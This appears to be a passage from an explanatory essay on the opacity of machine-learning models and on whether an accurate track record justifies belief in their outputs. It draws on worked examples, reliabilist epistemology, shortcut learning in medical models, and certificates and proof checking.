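On this account, a network's predictions are opaque for much the same reason as a simulation's. Boge considers what-opacity unique to deep networks. Søgaard replies that, if so, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, which people also attribute to other kinds of machine learning. The difference could be whether people can tell what a single number in the model represents. In the film classifier they can, however large it becomes. For example, a number might represent how often the word "dull" appears in bad reviews. In a deep network they usually can't, and making the network smaller would not change that.

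### Representations without labels

Humphreys later described this problem in machine learning as *representational opacity*. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys thought the representations in deep networks were implicit and distributed. People have to infer what an implicit representation refers to, and often nobody knows how. It might even correspond to an aspect of the world for which people have no concept.

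A psychiatrist can, for example, help engineers choose what a program should measure in brain scans, such as the thickness of the cortex, and colleagues will know what those measurements mean. If a neural network instead derives its own quantities from the pixels, they may predict an illness well without meaning anything to a psychiatrist.

A representation is *local* if each of its elements stands for one thing, as a variable for temperature does in a climate model. In a *distributed* representation, many units can together represent one feature, and each unit can help represent many features. For example, three features can share two units.

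### Three features in two units

Suppose that one layer of the hospital's network has only two units, so that its activation is a point on a flat sheet. The layer has to carry three facts about a patient: that her doctor is worried, that a parent has diabetes, and that she has recently taken steroids, which can raise blood sugar. With two features, each could have a direction at right angles to the other. A flat sheet has no room for a third direction at right angles to both, but training could settle on three directions spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart:

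- worried doctor: (1, 0)
- diabetic parent: (−0.5, 0.87)
- steroids: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of these is a unit vector, an arrow of length 1. (The 0.87 is √3/2, rounded.) The activation for a patient is the sum of the vectors for the features she has. To read one feature, the next layer multiplies the activation by that feature's vector, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the two products. Applying this calculation to two of the unit vectors gives 1 if they are the same and −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, if they are different. The next layer then replaces any negative reading with zero, or "clips" it.

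| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Readings (doctor, parent, steroids) | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Parent | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Steroids | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Doctor and parent | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Clipping perfectly recovers a feature that is present alone. When two are present, each reads only 0.5 because the other interferes with it. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the patient's readings are the same as those of someone with none of them.

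How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. If each occurs independently in one patient in a hundred, two or more will coincide in only about three patients in ten thousand. If each occurs in half of all patients, two or more will coincide in half of all patients. Researchers call this way of storing more features than there are units *superposition*, and it works best when features are rare.

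Neither unit has a single meaning. Unit 1 is at 1 for a worried doctor and at −0.5 for either of the other features alone, so it helps to represent all three. Someone who sees only that it is at −0.5 cannot tell a diabetic parent from a course of steroids. The units' values are also arbitrary, because an engineer could change them without changing any reading by rotating all three vectors by the same angle, both in this layer and in the next layer's weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the sheet, and that direction lines up with a unit only by luck.

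This is also some evidence that size doesn't fully explain a network's opacity. Two units are few enough to survey, yet examining them one at a time would reveal little about what they represent. Søgaard could fairly reply that anyone with the three vectors can decode the layer by hand. In a trained network, however, researchers have to find the vectors themselves among thousands of dimensions, without knowing in advance how many vectors there are or whether people have names for what they represent.

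Ratti accepts that such representations are opaque, but rejects Humphreys's conclusion that machine learning may push people away from the centre of science. Opacity is an obstacle to only some scientific goals. Biologists who want to explain a cancer would have to match the parts of a model to genes, proteins and processes, which Ratti considers impossible for the large models that perform best. If they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also decide which data to use, and whether missing a tumour is worse than raising a false alarm.

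These decisions give scientists a good deal of control over a model but don't reveal what its internal numbers represent. Ratti also warns that if a model can classify tumours but cannot explain them, biologists who rely on it may come to care more about classification and less about explanation.

### Is learning itself opaque?

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) examine the training of neural networks rather than finished networks. They use the term *learning opacity* for a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training, and of related events such as a failure to settle on good values. They compare training with complex natural systems and attribute its opacity to feedback and to its sensitivity to the data and to how it starts.

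A network with two weights is enough to show all of these. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂. Its only training example has an input of 1 and a target of 1, and the error to reduce is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². At each step, the usual training method changes the first weight to

w₁ − ε(w₁w₂ − 1)w₂,

where ε sets the size of the step, here 0.1. The rule for w₂ is the same with the weights exchanged.

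If w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 1, w₁ next becomes 0.55. If w₂ is 3 instead, w₁ becomes 0.35. The direction in which one weight moves depends on the other, and each change feeds back into the next. If both weights start at zero, they stay there and the network never learns. The direction also depends on the data. If the target is 2 instead of 1 and w₂ is 3, w₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.65 instead of falling to 0.35.

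In large networks the effects are harder to foresee. Stein and Raidl say that how engineers draw the random starting weights matters more than the exact values. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared two ways of drawing weights that differed only in how widely the weights were spread, and found that the networks' error rates on new examples differed by up to 12 percentage points. In another experiment, a network learned with one spread but not with another.

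A small change in the data can also have a large effect. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the resulting network classified 16 of 30 test images differently. The order of examples can also matter. When Bengio and others trained a network first on simple shapes, such as squares and circles, and then on more varied ones, its later performance depended on when they made the switch.

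Weather forecasters face a similar sensitivity, but they cannot measure the air exactly. Researchers who train a network have every number, but according to Stein and Raidl, they still cannot predict even roughly what a choice will do before they try it. Feedback makes a useful theory of the individual weights hard to find, so researchers run experiments and generalize from the results. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of those results.

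Stein and Raidl argue that nobody could remove these properties without fundamentally changing how networks learn, and conclude that some of the opacity may be irreducible. The premise is sound, since a network that was insensitive to its data would learn nothing, but the conclusion needs more support. The two-weight network has all three properties, yet a reader can work out by hand why it does everything it does. By Søgaard's test, then, the properties are not enough to make a simple model opaque. Opacity seems to require something else as well, most obviously size.

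Stein and Raidl also deny that learning opacity is a matter of cognitive limitation. Boge and Grünke give a reason to doubt this. They imagine a being like Laplace's demon, with a human sort of mind but vastly greater powers of calculation. Given the data and the starting weights, the demon could work through every step of training, so Boge and Grünke regard the opacity of networks, like that of simulations, as dependent on the observer. They admit that working through the steps would not automatically give the demon insight, as Beisbart's example of Susan also shows, but it would be an excellent start.

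People without such powers can sometimes manage with a coarser description. For example, ecologists have equations for how the numbers of foxes and rabbits rise and fall together, even though nobody can write a formula for every hunt by every fox. Stein and Raidl suggest looking for a similar level of description in machine learning.

Researchers have already made some progress in explaining how networks learn. Glorot and Bengio found that badly chosen starting weights can push many units into a range where their output barely responds to their input. Training changes the weights of such units very slowly, which explains why the whole network may stop improving. Engineers can understand this and choose better starting weights without following any single weight. There may well be no way to predict a large network's exact weights without training it, but that would be a much narrower limit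 than irreducible opacity about how networks learn.

### Two opaque tools for studying black holes

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links radio telescopes around the world to make images of black holes, mainly M87*, in the galaxy M87, and Sagittarius A*, at the centre of our own. Doboszewski and Elder find opacity in the simulations astronomers use to interpret the images and in some of the machine-learning methods astronomers have proposed for future work.

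The simulations follow hot, magnetized plasma as it moves around a black hole. To test them for Sagittarius A*, the EHT team drew up eleven observational constraints, including the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard models satisfied all eleven. Two satisfied nine when the team set aside the constraints on variability. Six less conventional models passed every test at first, but when the team ran longer simulations, each failed at least one.

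Doboszewski and Elder argue that these models are opaque because scientists cannot tell which features account for their successes and failures. Failing a test does not by itself make a model opaque. The models may leave out some physics, the team may have measured or applied one of the constraints wrongly, or the numerical methods may be at fault. Astronomers understand what the simulated density and magnetic field represent, but they cannot trace the wrong result to its cause. They have less trouble with M87*, for which a clear group of models does fit the observations.

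The problem is different for α-DPI, a method that uses a deep network to propose values for features of an image, such as the diameter of a bright crescent, and then checks how well each proposal fits the telescope's data. An astronomer knows what a diameter is and can examine the fit, but does not know what the numbers inside the network represent.

The opacity of simulations can also affect a fairly transparent learning method trained on their output. PRIMO, which researchers used to make a sharper image of M87*, extracts a set of basic patterns from 30,720 simulated snapshots and combines them to fit the telescope's data. It does not currently rely on a deep network, and its procedure is comparatively easy to follow. But the patterns come from the plasma simulations, so if PRIMO were applied to Sagittarius A*, it could reproduce the simulations' faults, which nobody has yet identified.

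For M87*, there is evidence that this dependence is not severe. When researchers replaced the simulated black holes with random, noise-like structures, PRIMO could still reconstruct images, though it needed more patterns. The methods that produced the original EHT images of both black holes did not use the plasma simulations, so those images avoid the problem.

The table compares simulations, human experts and trained networks in typical cases.

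| | Simulation | Human expert | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the rules | Mostly equations that people wrote, plus some fitted numbers | Teaching and practice | Training on examples |
| What others can examine | The code and every stored value | Judgments, errors and explanations | Every weight, activation and output |
| Meaning of the internal parts | Usually known | Largely unknown, though experts share many categories with colleagues | Usually unknown |
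| Main obstacle to finding the operative reason | Too many interacting steps | Little direct access to the process | Unlabelled internal categories as well as too many steps |
| A way to look for it | Change one part and run it again | Study the pattern of errors | Change an activation and compare outputs |

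## Is a good track record enough to justify belief?

The hospital's doctors cannot say why its program flags a patient, but they can check that its flags are right 97% of the time, a better record than many human experts have. Whether that record justifies a doctor in believing the next flag depends on what makes any belief justified, a question philosophers debated long before it was applied to machines.

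### Reliable processes

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief's justification depends on how the believer formed it. People regard beliefs formed by wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization as unjustified, and these processes often produce false beliefs. Sight, memory and careful reasoning produce mostly true ones. Goldman concluded that reliability distinguishes justified beliefs from unjustified ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), his basic principle is that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. If the process starts from other beliefs, as an inference does, those must be justified too. Philosophers call this theory process reliabilism.

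The process need not be infallible, but well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true. Goldman left the exact proportion vague because the everyday idea of justification is vague. A lucky run of true beliefs is not enough. Durán and Formanek quote his comparison with an espresso machine, in which a good cup from a reliable machine makes a good next cup likely, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine does not. For a reliabilist, then, a belief is justified because the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, and a good track record is only evidence of that tendency.

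Reliabilists think a belief can be justified even if the believer doesn't know that the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, contrasts this with a tradition going back to Descartes, in which people justify their beliefs by considerations they can find on reflection. Most people who trust their eyes know nothing about how the brain processes light, and reliabilists think they don't need to. The theory would appeal to anyone with an accurate program that nobody can explain.

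### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour objected to simple reliabilism in 1980 with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own powers in particular. Norman has a hunch that the US president is in New York, and believes it. Under simple reliabilism, his belief is justified because a reliable process produced it. BonJour thought this was wrong because Norman has no reason to believe he is clairvoyant. And if Norman doesn't believe he is, he has no idea how he could know where the president is, so he should stop believing the president is in New York.

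Keith Lehrer imagines a man called Truetemp who has a similar problem. A surgeon secretly implants a thermometer in Truetemp's scalp, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp finds himself thinking that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He is right, but he has no reason to think he can tell the temperature so precisely, and he never checks.

Goldman later suggested that people judge such cases from mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable. Clairvoyance may be on neither list, but it resembles extra-sensory perception, which many people consider unreliable, so they call Norman's belief unjustified even though his hunches are always right in the story. This explains the judgment but does not show whether it is correct. It also helps less with Truetemp, since people have no existing view about whether secretly implanted thermometers are reliable.

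Jack Lyons answered that a reliable faculty justifies such beliefs only if it develops through some mixture of learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Beddor tests this with an imaginary character, Noramoon, whose species evolved clairvoyance. She is born without the power but gains it an hour later through an accident with radioactive waste. By Lyons's condition, her beliefs are unjustified and her relatives' beliefs are justified, though her hunches are even more reliable than theirs. Beddor is inclined to think her beliefs are just as good as theirs.

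Another of Goldman's replies is more useful here. He argued that Norman has evidence against his belief, because if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his unexplained beliefs kept turning out to be true. Philosophers call evidence that removes a belief's justification a *defeater*. Beddor supports this diagnosis with Baby Norman, who is clairvoyant but too young to have noticed that he lacks evidence of his power. When the baby believes by clairvoyance that his father is in the kitchen, Beddor finds nothing irrational about it. Other readers may still think that the baby's hunch is worth less than what he sees and hears.

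If the diagnosis is right, a track record would solve Norman's problem. If he had checked thousands of his hunches against the next day's newspapers, he would have excellent grounds for believing the next one. He would still not know how the hunches arose, and would be in much the same position as the hospital's doctors.

Durán and Formanek include a requirement of this kind in computational reliabilism. Under ordinary reliabilism, people do not have to justify their belief that a process is reliable, but Durán and Formanek require researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods they use to test a simulation. BonJour's objection therefore largely does not apply to their version. However, the reasons for trusting one test may rest on another test, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

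The system's outputs also have to be checked against something other than the system itself. Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was therefore right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank. A hospital would repeat her mistake if its doctors entered "diabetes" in the notes of every patient the program flagged, and then used those notes as evidence that the program was right.

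### Reliability without a look inside

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism from simulations to machine learning. It contrasts two definitions of justified belief in an algorithm's output. Under *transparency*, a person is justified if somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at the output, and the person has reasons to believe that explanation. For example, a method called LIME might show that "sneeze" and "headache" in a patient's record contributed to a prediction of flu, while "no fatigue" counted against it.

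Under *reliability*, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and its makers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of what Durán calls reliability indicators. He groups these into three types:

- **Technical performance** includes accuracy on new data, sound handling of errors, and a history of success with the same methods.
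- **Computer-based scientific practice** is the use of expert knowledge and established theories, concepts and classifications in building the algorithm.
- **Social construction of reliability** covers the debates, experiments and replications through which a community accepts or rejects the results.

Durán's main example of success is BenevolentAI, a system that searches a network of known relations among diseases, genes and drugs. Early in the pandemic, researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system's search method had worked well elsewhere, and the network represented accepted biology. Other scientists then warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers accepted limits on its use.

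The example gives less support than it seems to for relying on systems without transparency. A biologist can see in the network that baricitinib inhibits a protein associated with the virus's entry into cells, which is a reason supporting the choice. Durán also imagines a version without this built-in biology. He says researchers would be justified in believing its suggestion only after relating it to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. Much of the justification for believing a truly opaque system would therefore come from work done after it produced its output.

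No single indicator guarantees reliability, and Durán's example of failure scores high on the most obvious one. He leaves open how to weigh the indicators when they conflict.

### A classifier of faces

*Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) describes an attempt to tell criminals from other people by their faces. Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55. They classed the men in 1,126 of the photographs as non-criminals and those in the other 730 as criminals, although 330 of the 730 came from notices of wanted suspects. They cropped each photograph to the face and upper neck and trained four kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart.

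The best classifier was a neural network, which sorted 89.51 per cent of the photographs correctly. Always answering "non-criminal" would have been right about 61 per cent of the time. Durán gives the network's accuracy as about 95 per cent, but that figure, 0.9540, is the chance that the network gives a higher "criminal" score to a random photograph from the criminal set than to a random one from the other set.

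Wu and Zhang then relabelled the photographs at random and repeated the experiment. Average accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the original result did not come from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples instead of learning a pattern that holds for new ones.

The test with random labels could hardly have produced any other result. Wu and Zhang scored each classifier on photographs kept out of its training, and learning one set of random labels cannot help a classifier predict another. Shuffling the labels also broke their connection with the sources of the photographs as thoroughly as their connection with crime, so a classifier that had learned only to tell the two sources apart would have failed in the same way.

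Police departments and the public security ministry supplied the criminals' photographs, while the non-criminals' photographs came from the internet, mostly from portraits that firms and other organizations had taken for their websites. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) points out that any difference between the two sources matches the labels perfectly, so the network can use it. All four classifiers did fairly well, which Wu and Zhang took as further support. But all four learned from the same photographs, and agreement between models is good evidence only if they are unlikely to share a mistake.

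Wu and Zhang tried to rule out one such difference, traces left by different cameras, by adding random noise to the pictures. The network's accuracy fell from 89.5 to about 77 per cent, still well above chance. But noise does not remove a facial expression. The features that best separated the groups were the curve of the upper lip, the distance between the inner corners of the eyes, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. Critics suspected that the network was detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in composite faces of the non-criminals, though the faces looked somewhat more relaxed. That difference could also come from the source of the photos, since men posing for their firm's website have good reason to look relaxed.

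Even if the accuracy were genuine, it would not justify calling anyone a criminal. Wu and Zhang make this point themselves with Bayes' theorem. They assume that the network flags 89 per cent of criminals and 7 per cent of other men, and that 0.36 per cent of the population are criminals. Among 100,000 men, it would flag about 320 of the 360 criminals and about 6,975 of the 99,640 others. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is therefore

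320 / (320 + 6,975) ≈ 4.4 per cent.

The researchers opposed any practical use of their method. They conceded that treating convictions as the truth about criminality was "a serious oversight" and that accuracy would probably fall if they could control for the men's social and economic status.

In Durán's view, the classifier performs well technically but has almost no connection with criminology, psychology or law. Who counts as a criminal depends on legislation, policing and social conditions, and nobody built any of this into the network. This is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a measurement measures what it is supposed to measure. The network may be quite reliable at sorting these photographs by source, but the label "criminal" is no reason to think it is reliable at anything else.

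Durán also uses the case to argue against transparency, because an account of how the network produced its scores would not justify believing them. He is right about that, since an operative reason need not be a supporting one. But Wu and Zhang measured accuracy by comparing outputs with labels, which is how one compiles a track record, so he is wrong to treat their appeal to accuracy as an appeal to the network's inner workings. Their case is a warning against relying on a track record alone. Transparency could have helped, because someone who found that the network relied on relaxed mouths would have had a good reason to reject it. Durán grants in a footnote that a defender of transparency could argue along these lines.

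### What a test can establish

A clean test can still be strong evidence. Suppose another of the hospital's programs checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of drugs and makes no mistake in 3,000 test cases. If its true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a run is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

A program with an error rate above 0.1 per cent has less than about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without a mistake. Statisticians therefore say that 3,000 clean trials put the error rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For n clean trials the limit is roughly 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that errors are rarer than one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

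The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If 3,000 prescriptions include thirty from each of a hundred patients, they are not independent, because a program that mishandles one of a patient's prescriptions may well mishandle the rest. The limit also applies only to cases like those in the test. If none of the patients was pregnant, the test puts no limit on the error rate for pregnant women.

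A group can also be present in the test but disappear in the average. Suppose a different program gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 patients, and 100 of the patients are over eighty:

| Patients | Right | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over eighty | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 890 | 900 | 98.9% |
| All | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, 60 per cent may be little better than tossing a coin. If half of a clinic's patients are over eighty and the program is as accurate as before within each group, its overall accuracy there will be about 79 per cent. Durán mentions a real program that failed to transfer, IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had been a success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched those of local doctors. Its American success was a poor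 guide to whether doctors elsewhere would agree with it, though their disagreement doesn't prove that the program was wrong.

The table also illustrates the best-known difficulty for reliabilism, the *generality problem*. People can describe the process behind any belief broadly or narrowly, and each description may have its own reliability. When the program diagnoses a woman of eighty-four, the process could be "the program's diagnoses", which are right 95 per cent of the time, or "its diagnoses of people over eighty", which are right 60 per cent of the time. The narrower description seems better here, but further narrowing eventually leaves a group that contains only her, and the reliability is then either 0 or 100 per cent.

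The philosopher James Beebe proposed judging reliability within the broadest group that has no further statistically relevant divisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records the objection that this may still fail to pick out one group, or may shrink the group until reliability just means being right. Opaque programs add a practical difficulty, because the division that matters may follow an internal category that nobody has thought of, such as "patients whose doctors are already worried", so nobody will check the program's accuracy for that group.

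Reliability can also change after the test. Matthew Frise points out that weather forecasts are more reliable than they used to be, so a reliabilist has to say which period counts. The hospital's program could instead become less reliable. If doctors begin testing everyone's blood sugar six times a year, the program will no longer work, even though the record of its past performance was entirely accurate.

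Durán and Formanek discuss a different worry, which Symons and Horner raised about software in science. Nobody could test every path through a large program within a human timescale. A program with 100 yes-or-no branches in a row has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

Sampling avoids part of this problem. If the 3,000 prescriptions were a random sample of the hospital's work, we can use them to estimate an upper limit on the program's error rate however many paths it contains, just as a poll can estimate a vote without reaching every voter. But they can't rule out a serious mistake on a path that patients seldom trigger. Such a mistake hardly matters in a program that recommends films, but in one that sets radiation doses it may matter more than the overall error rate.

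The philosopher Ramón Alvarado has argued that people who rely on a system also need to know *how* it fails. Two programs may each be wrong once in a hundred cases, but one fails unpredictably and the other fails whenever a patient has kidney disease. Their records are equally good, but doctors can avoid only the second program's errors, by sending patients with kidney disease to a specialist. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses in the 1980s, illustrates the danger of not knowing how a system fails. Durán notes that its software had not been thoroughly tested and gave cryptic error messages, and that the machine had no independent safety mechanism to catch a software failure.

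A reliabilist can answer that knowledge of failures is just one more reliability indicator, and Durán counts a history of failures among them. People can often learn a system's weaknesses from its outputs alone, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with the chick sexers, but they need to choose the right cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on computer simulations, the philosopher Wendy Parker complains that scientists often do little more than set a simulation's output beside observations. She recommends listing the typical errors and designing tests to expose them. A good test is one the system would probably fail if the hypothesis about it were false. The random labels in the face study were not such a test, but using photographs of both groups from a single source would have come much closer.

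### Right answers on the wrong basis

In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that predicts the answer in its training data but fails elsewhere. In a well-known medical example from the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could be treated at home. One model produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death.

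In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. If a hospital had sent them home because the model predicted they were at low risk, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. A neural network was the most accurate of the models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

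Checking accuracy for asthma patients separately would not have revealed the problem, because the prediction was correct for them. The record did not show how patients would fare if doctors acted on the prediction. Durán uses the case, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, to argue that technical performance and scientific practice are not enough unless the people who will use a system also scrutinize it. The 2015 paper also offered a partial remedy. Its model was about as accurate as more opaque models, but it graphed each feature's effect so that doctors could see the asthma effect and remove it.

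The problem seen in hospital records of the 1990s also appeared in neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In 2021 Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found that the networks relied partly on features such as text markers on the images, and did much worse on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data. As in the face study, the positive and negative examples had often come from different sources.

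In these cases the shortcut eventually gives wrong or dangerous results. A model can also give excellent predictions without using the law that explains them. Kepler could predict planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits decades before Newton explained those shapes by gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network trained on orbits would learn Newton's law of gravity.

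They trained it on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On systems it had not seen, its predictions scored above 0.9999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network had already been using something like this law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict forces well.

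The model's force predictions were poor. When a program searched for the formula that best described them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The same program found Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a comparison model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

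The comparison was a little unfair, since a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, and the network had only positions as data. But three of the five formulas did not contain the distance, and missing masses don't obviously explain that. The researchers found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks usually produced legal moves, but when the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

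These experiments test what a network does after extra training, so they are indirect evidence about how it made its original predictions. They also don't show that trusting those predictions for ordinary orbits would be wrong. The network lacked a basis that carried over to a new question.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) have since traced much of the failure to the network's design and training. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so before training, the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could not learn gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that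 small errors would not build up when a network predicted many steps ahead.

These networks predicted orbits well, but what they learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With a long history of positions, a network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. With only the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of gravitational force. Newton's theory explains why recent positions are enough. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, h is a short time step and the units make the sun's gravitational strength 1, then

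**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(before) − h² **r**(now)/|**r**(now)|³.

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in a step of 0.2. The formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. An ellipse fitted to a hundred earlier positions would give the same answer.

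While a planet is undisturbed, researchers cannot tell from a network's successful predictions whether it calculates forces or fits a curve to the planet's past positions. The difference would appear if a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit. Once the star had gone, a network that calculates forces would need only two new positions to predict correctly again, whereas a curve fitted to the whole history would still be wrong. To discover the method before such an event, researchers have to devise unusual tests or examine the network's internals.

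### When accuracy matters more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that demanding explanations from medical systems can be a mistake. Doctors often know that a treatment works long before anyone knows why. They prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still use lithium for bipolar disorder although nobody is sure how it works. Plausible theories have also often led doctors to recommend treatments that careful trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London thinks that insisting on an explainable system may lead to avoidable deaths if an opaque one diagnoses patients more accurately.

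London's argument is strong when the evidence for an opaque system is comparable to the evidence for a drug. In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives the drug, so the patients who get it do not differ systematically from the others, and the trial measures what happens when doctors use it. A test on old records has no random assignment and does not measure the effects of using a system. The pneumonia models were accurate on old records, but measuring what their advice did to patients with asthma would have required a trial, at some risk to those patients. The argument therefore supports opaque systems that have gone through trials in the conditions where doctors will use them. Even then, the results may go out of date sooner than a drug trial's, because a hospital can change its testing policy overnight, while human biology changes slowly.

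Maya Krishnan, in *Against Interpretability* (2020), doubts that opacity is as important a problem as people assume. She argues that terms such as "interpretable" have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other aims, such as justified reliance or avoiding discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a hospital can find out whether a program treats older patients worse by comparing its error rates across age groups, without knowing anything about its weights.

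This works perfectly for the patients over eighty in the table, but less well when nobody knows which comparison to make. A comparison of error rates would have missed the asthma problem, which the researchers had not thought to test for and noticed by reading a rule. Krishnan's argument is compatible with this, because someone can accept that explanations are sometimes the best way to find an error and still deny that every responsible use of a program requires an explanation.

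Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, hold science to a stricter standard. They argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. To see the disagreement, suppose an oracle answers any chemistry question but never explains itself, and chemists have checked 3,000 of its answers without finding a mistake. It would be unreasonable to ignore its answer about the boiling point of a new compound. But a chemist who only wrote the answer down would not know why the compound boils at that temperature, or what would happen if one atom were different.

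A reliabilist can reply that the chemist lacks understanding rather than justification. This seems right for the boiling point of a compound much like those already checked. For a kind of compound that nobody has tested, the clean record supports the oracle's answer only if the new compound resembles the old ones in whatever respects affect the oracle's answers. She can use chemistry to judge which compounds are similar, but not whether the oracle processes them in the same way. She can still treat its answer as a suggestion and look for independent support from an experiment or a calculation.

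## Can an opaque system give an answer whose reasons can be checked separately?

A chemist who wants independent support for an oracle's answer may have to run an experiment to get it. Other answers are easy to support once somebody has them. If a program that nobody understands reports that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, anyone can check:

83 × 97 = 8,300 − 249 = 8,051.

A program may find a number's factors by using an ingenious theorem, trying one number after another, or guessing. If the factors multiply to give the original number, that is a complete reason to accept the answer, regardless of how the program found them or how often it has been wrong before.

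In computer science, a *certificate* is information that lets someone confirm an answer without repeating the search for it. Certificates are most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. The saving is small for 8,051, because someone who divided it by each prime number in turn would reach 83 at the twenty-third attempt. Finding the factors of a number with several hundred digits can take an enormous amount of computing, but a laptop can multiply them almost instantly to check the answer.

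A certificate for a negative answer is less obvious. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. If three do, they are the certificate for "yes". A certificate for "no" can use remainders. For the list −8, 1, 3, 6, 13, a program could report that exactly two triples have a sum divisible by 5, namely 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 and 1 + 6 + 13 = 20. Zero is divisible by 5, so a triple that added up to zero would have to be one of these, and neither does. The person checking must also confirm that there are only two such triples, but for a long list it is much quicker to count triples by their remainders than to add up every one.

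Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, cite the general result that a checker with a suitable certificate can verify either a yes or a no answer for n numbers in roughly n^1.5 steps. The textbook method of solving 3SUM takes about n² steps. For a million numbers, ignoring smaller factors, checking takes about a billion steps and solving takes about a trillion.

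### What a proof checker does

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical statement. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones of the form "A" and "if A, then B". Here is the end of such a list:

1. 8,051 = 83 × 97.
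2. If 8,051 = 83 × 97, then 8,051 is not prime.
3. 8,051 is not prime.

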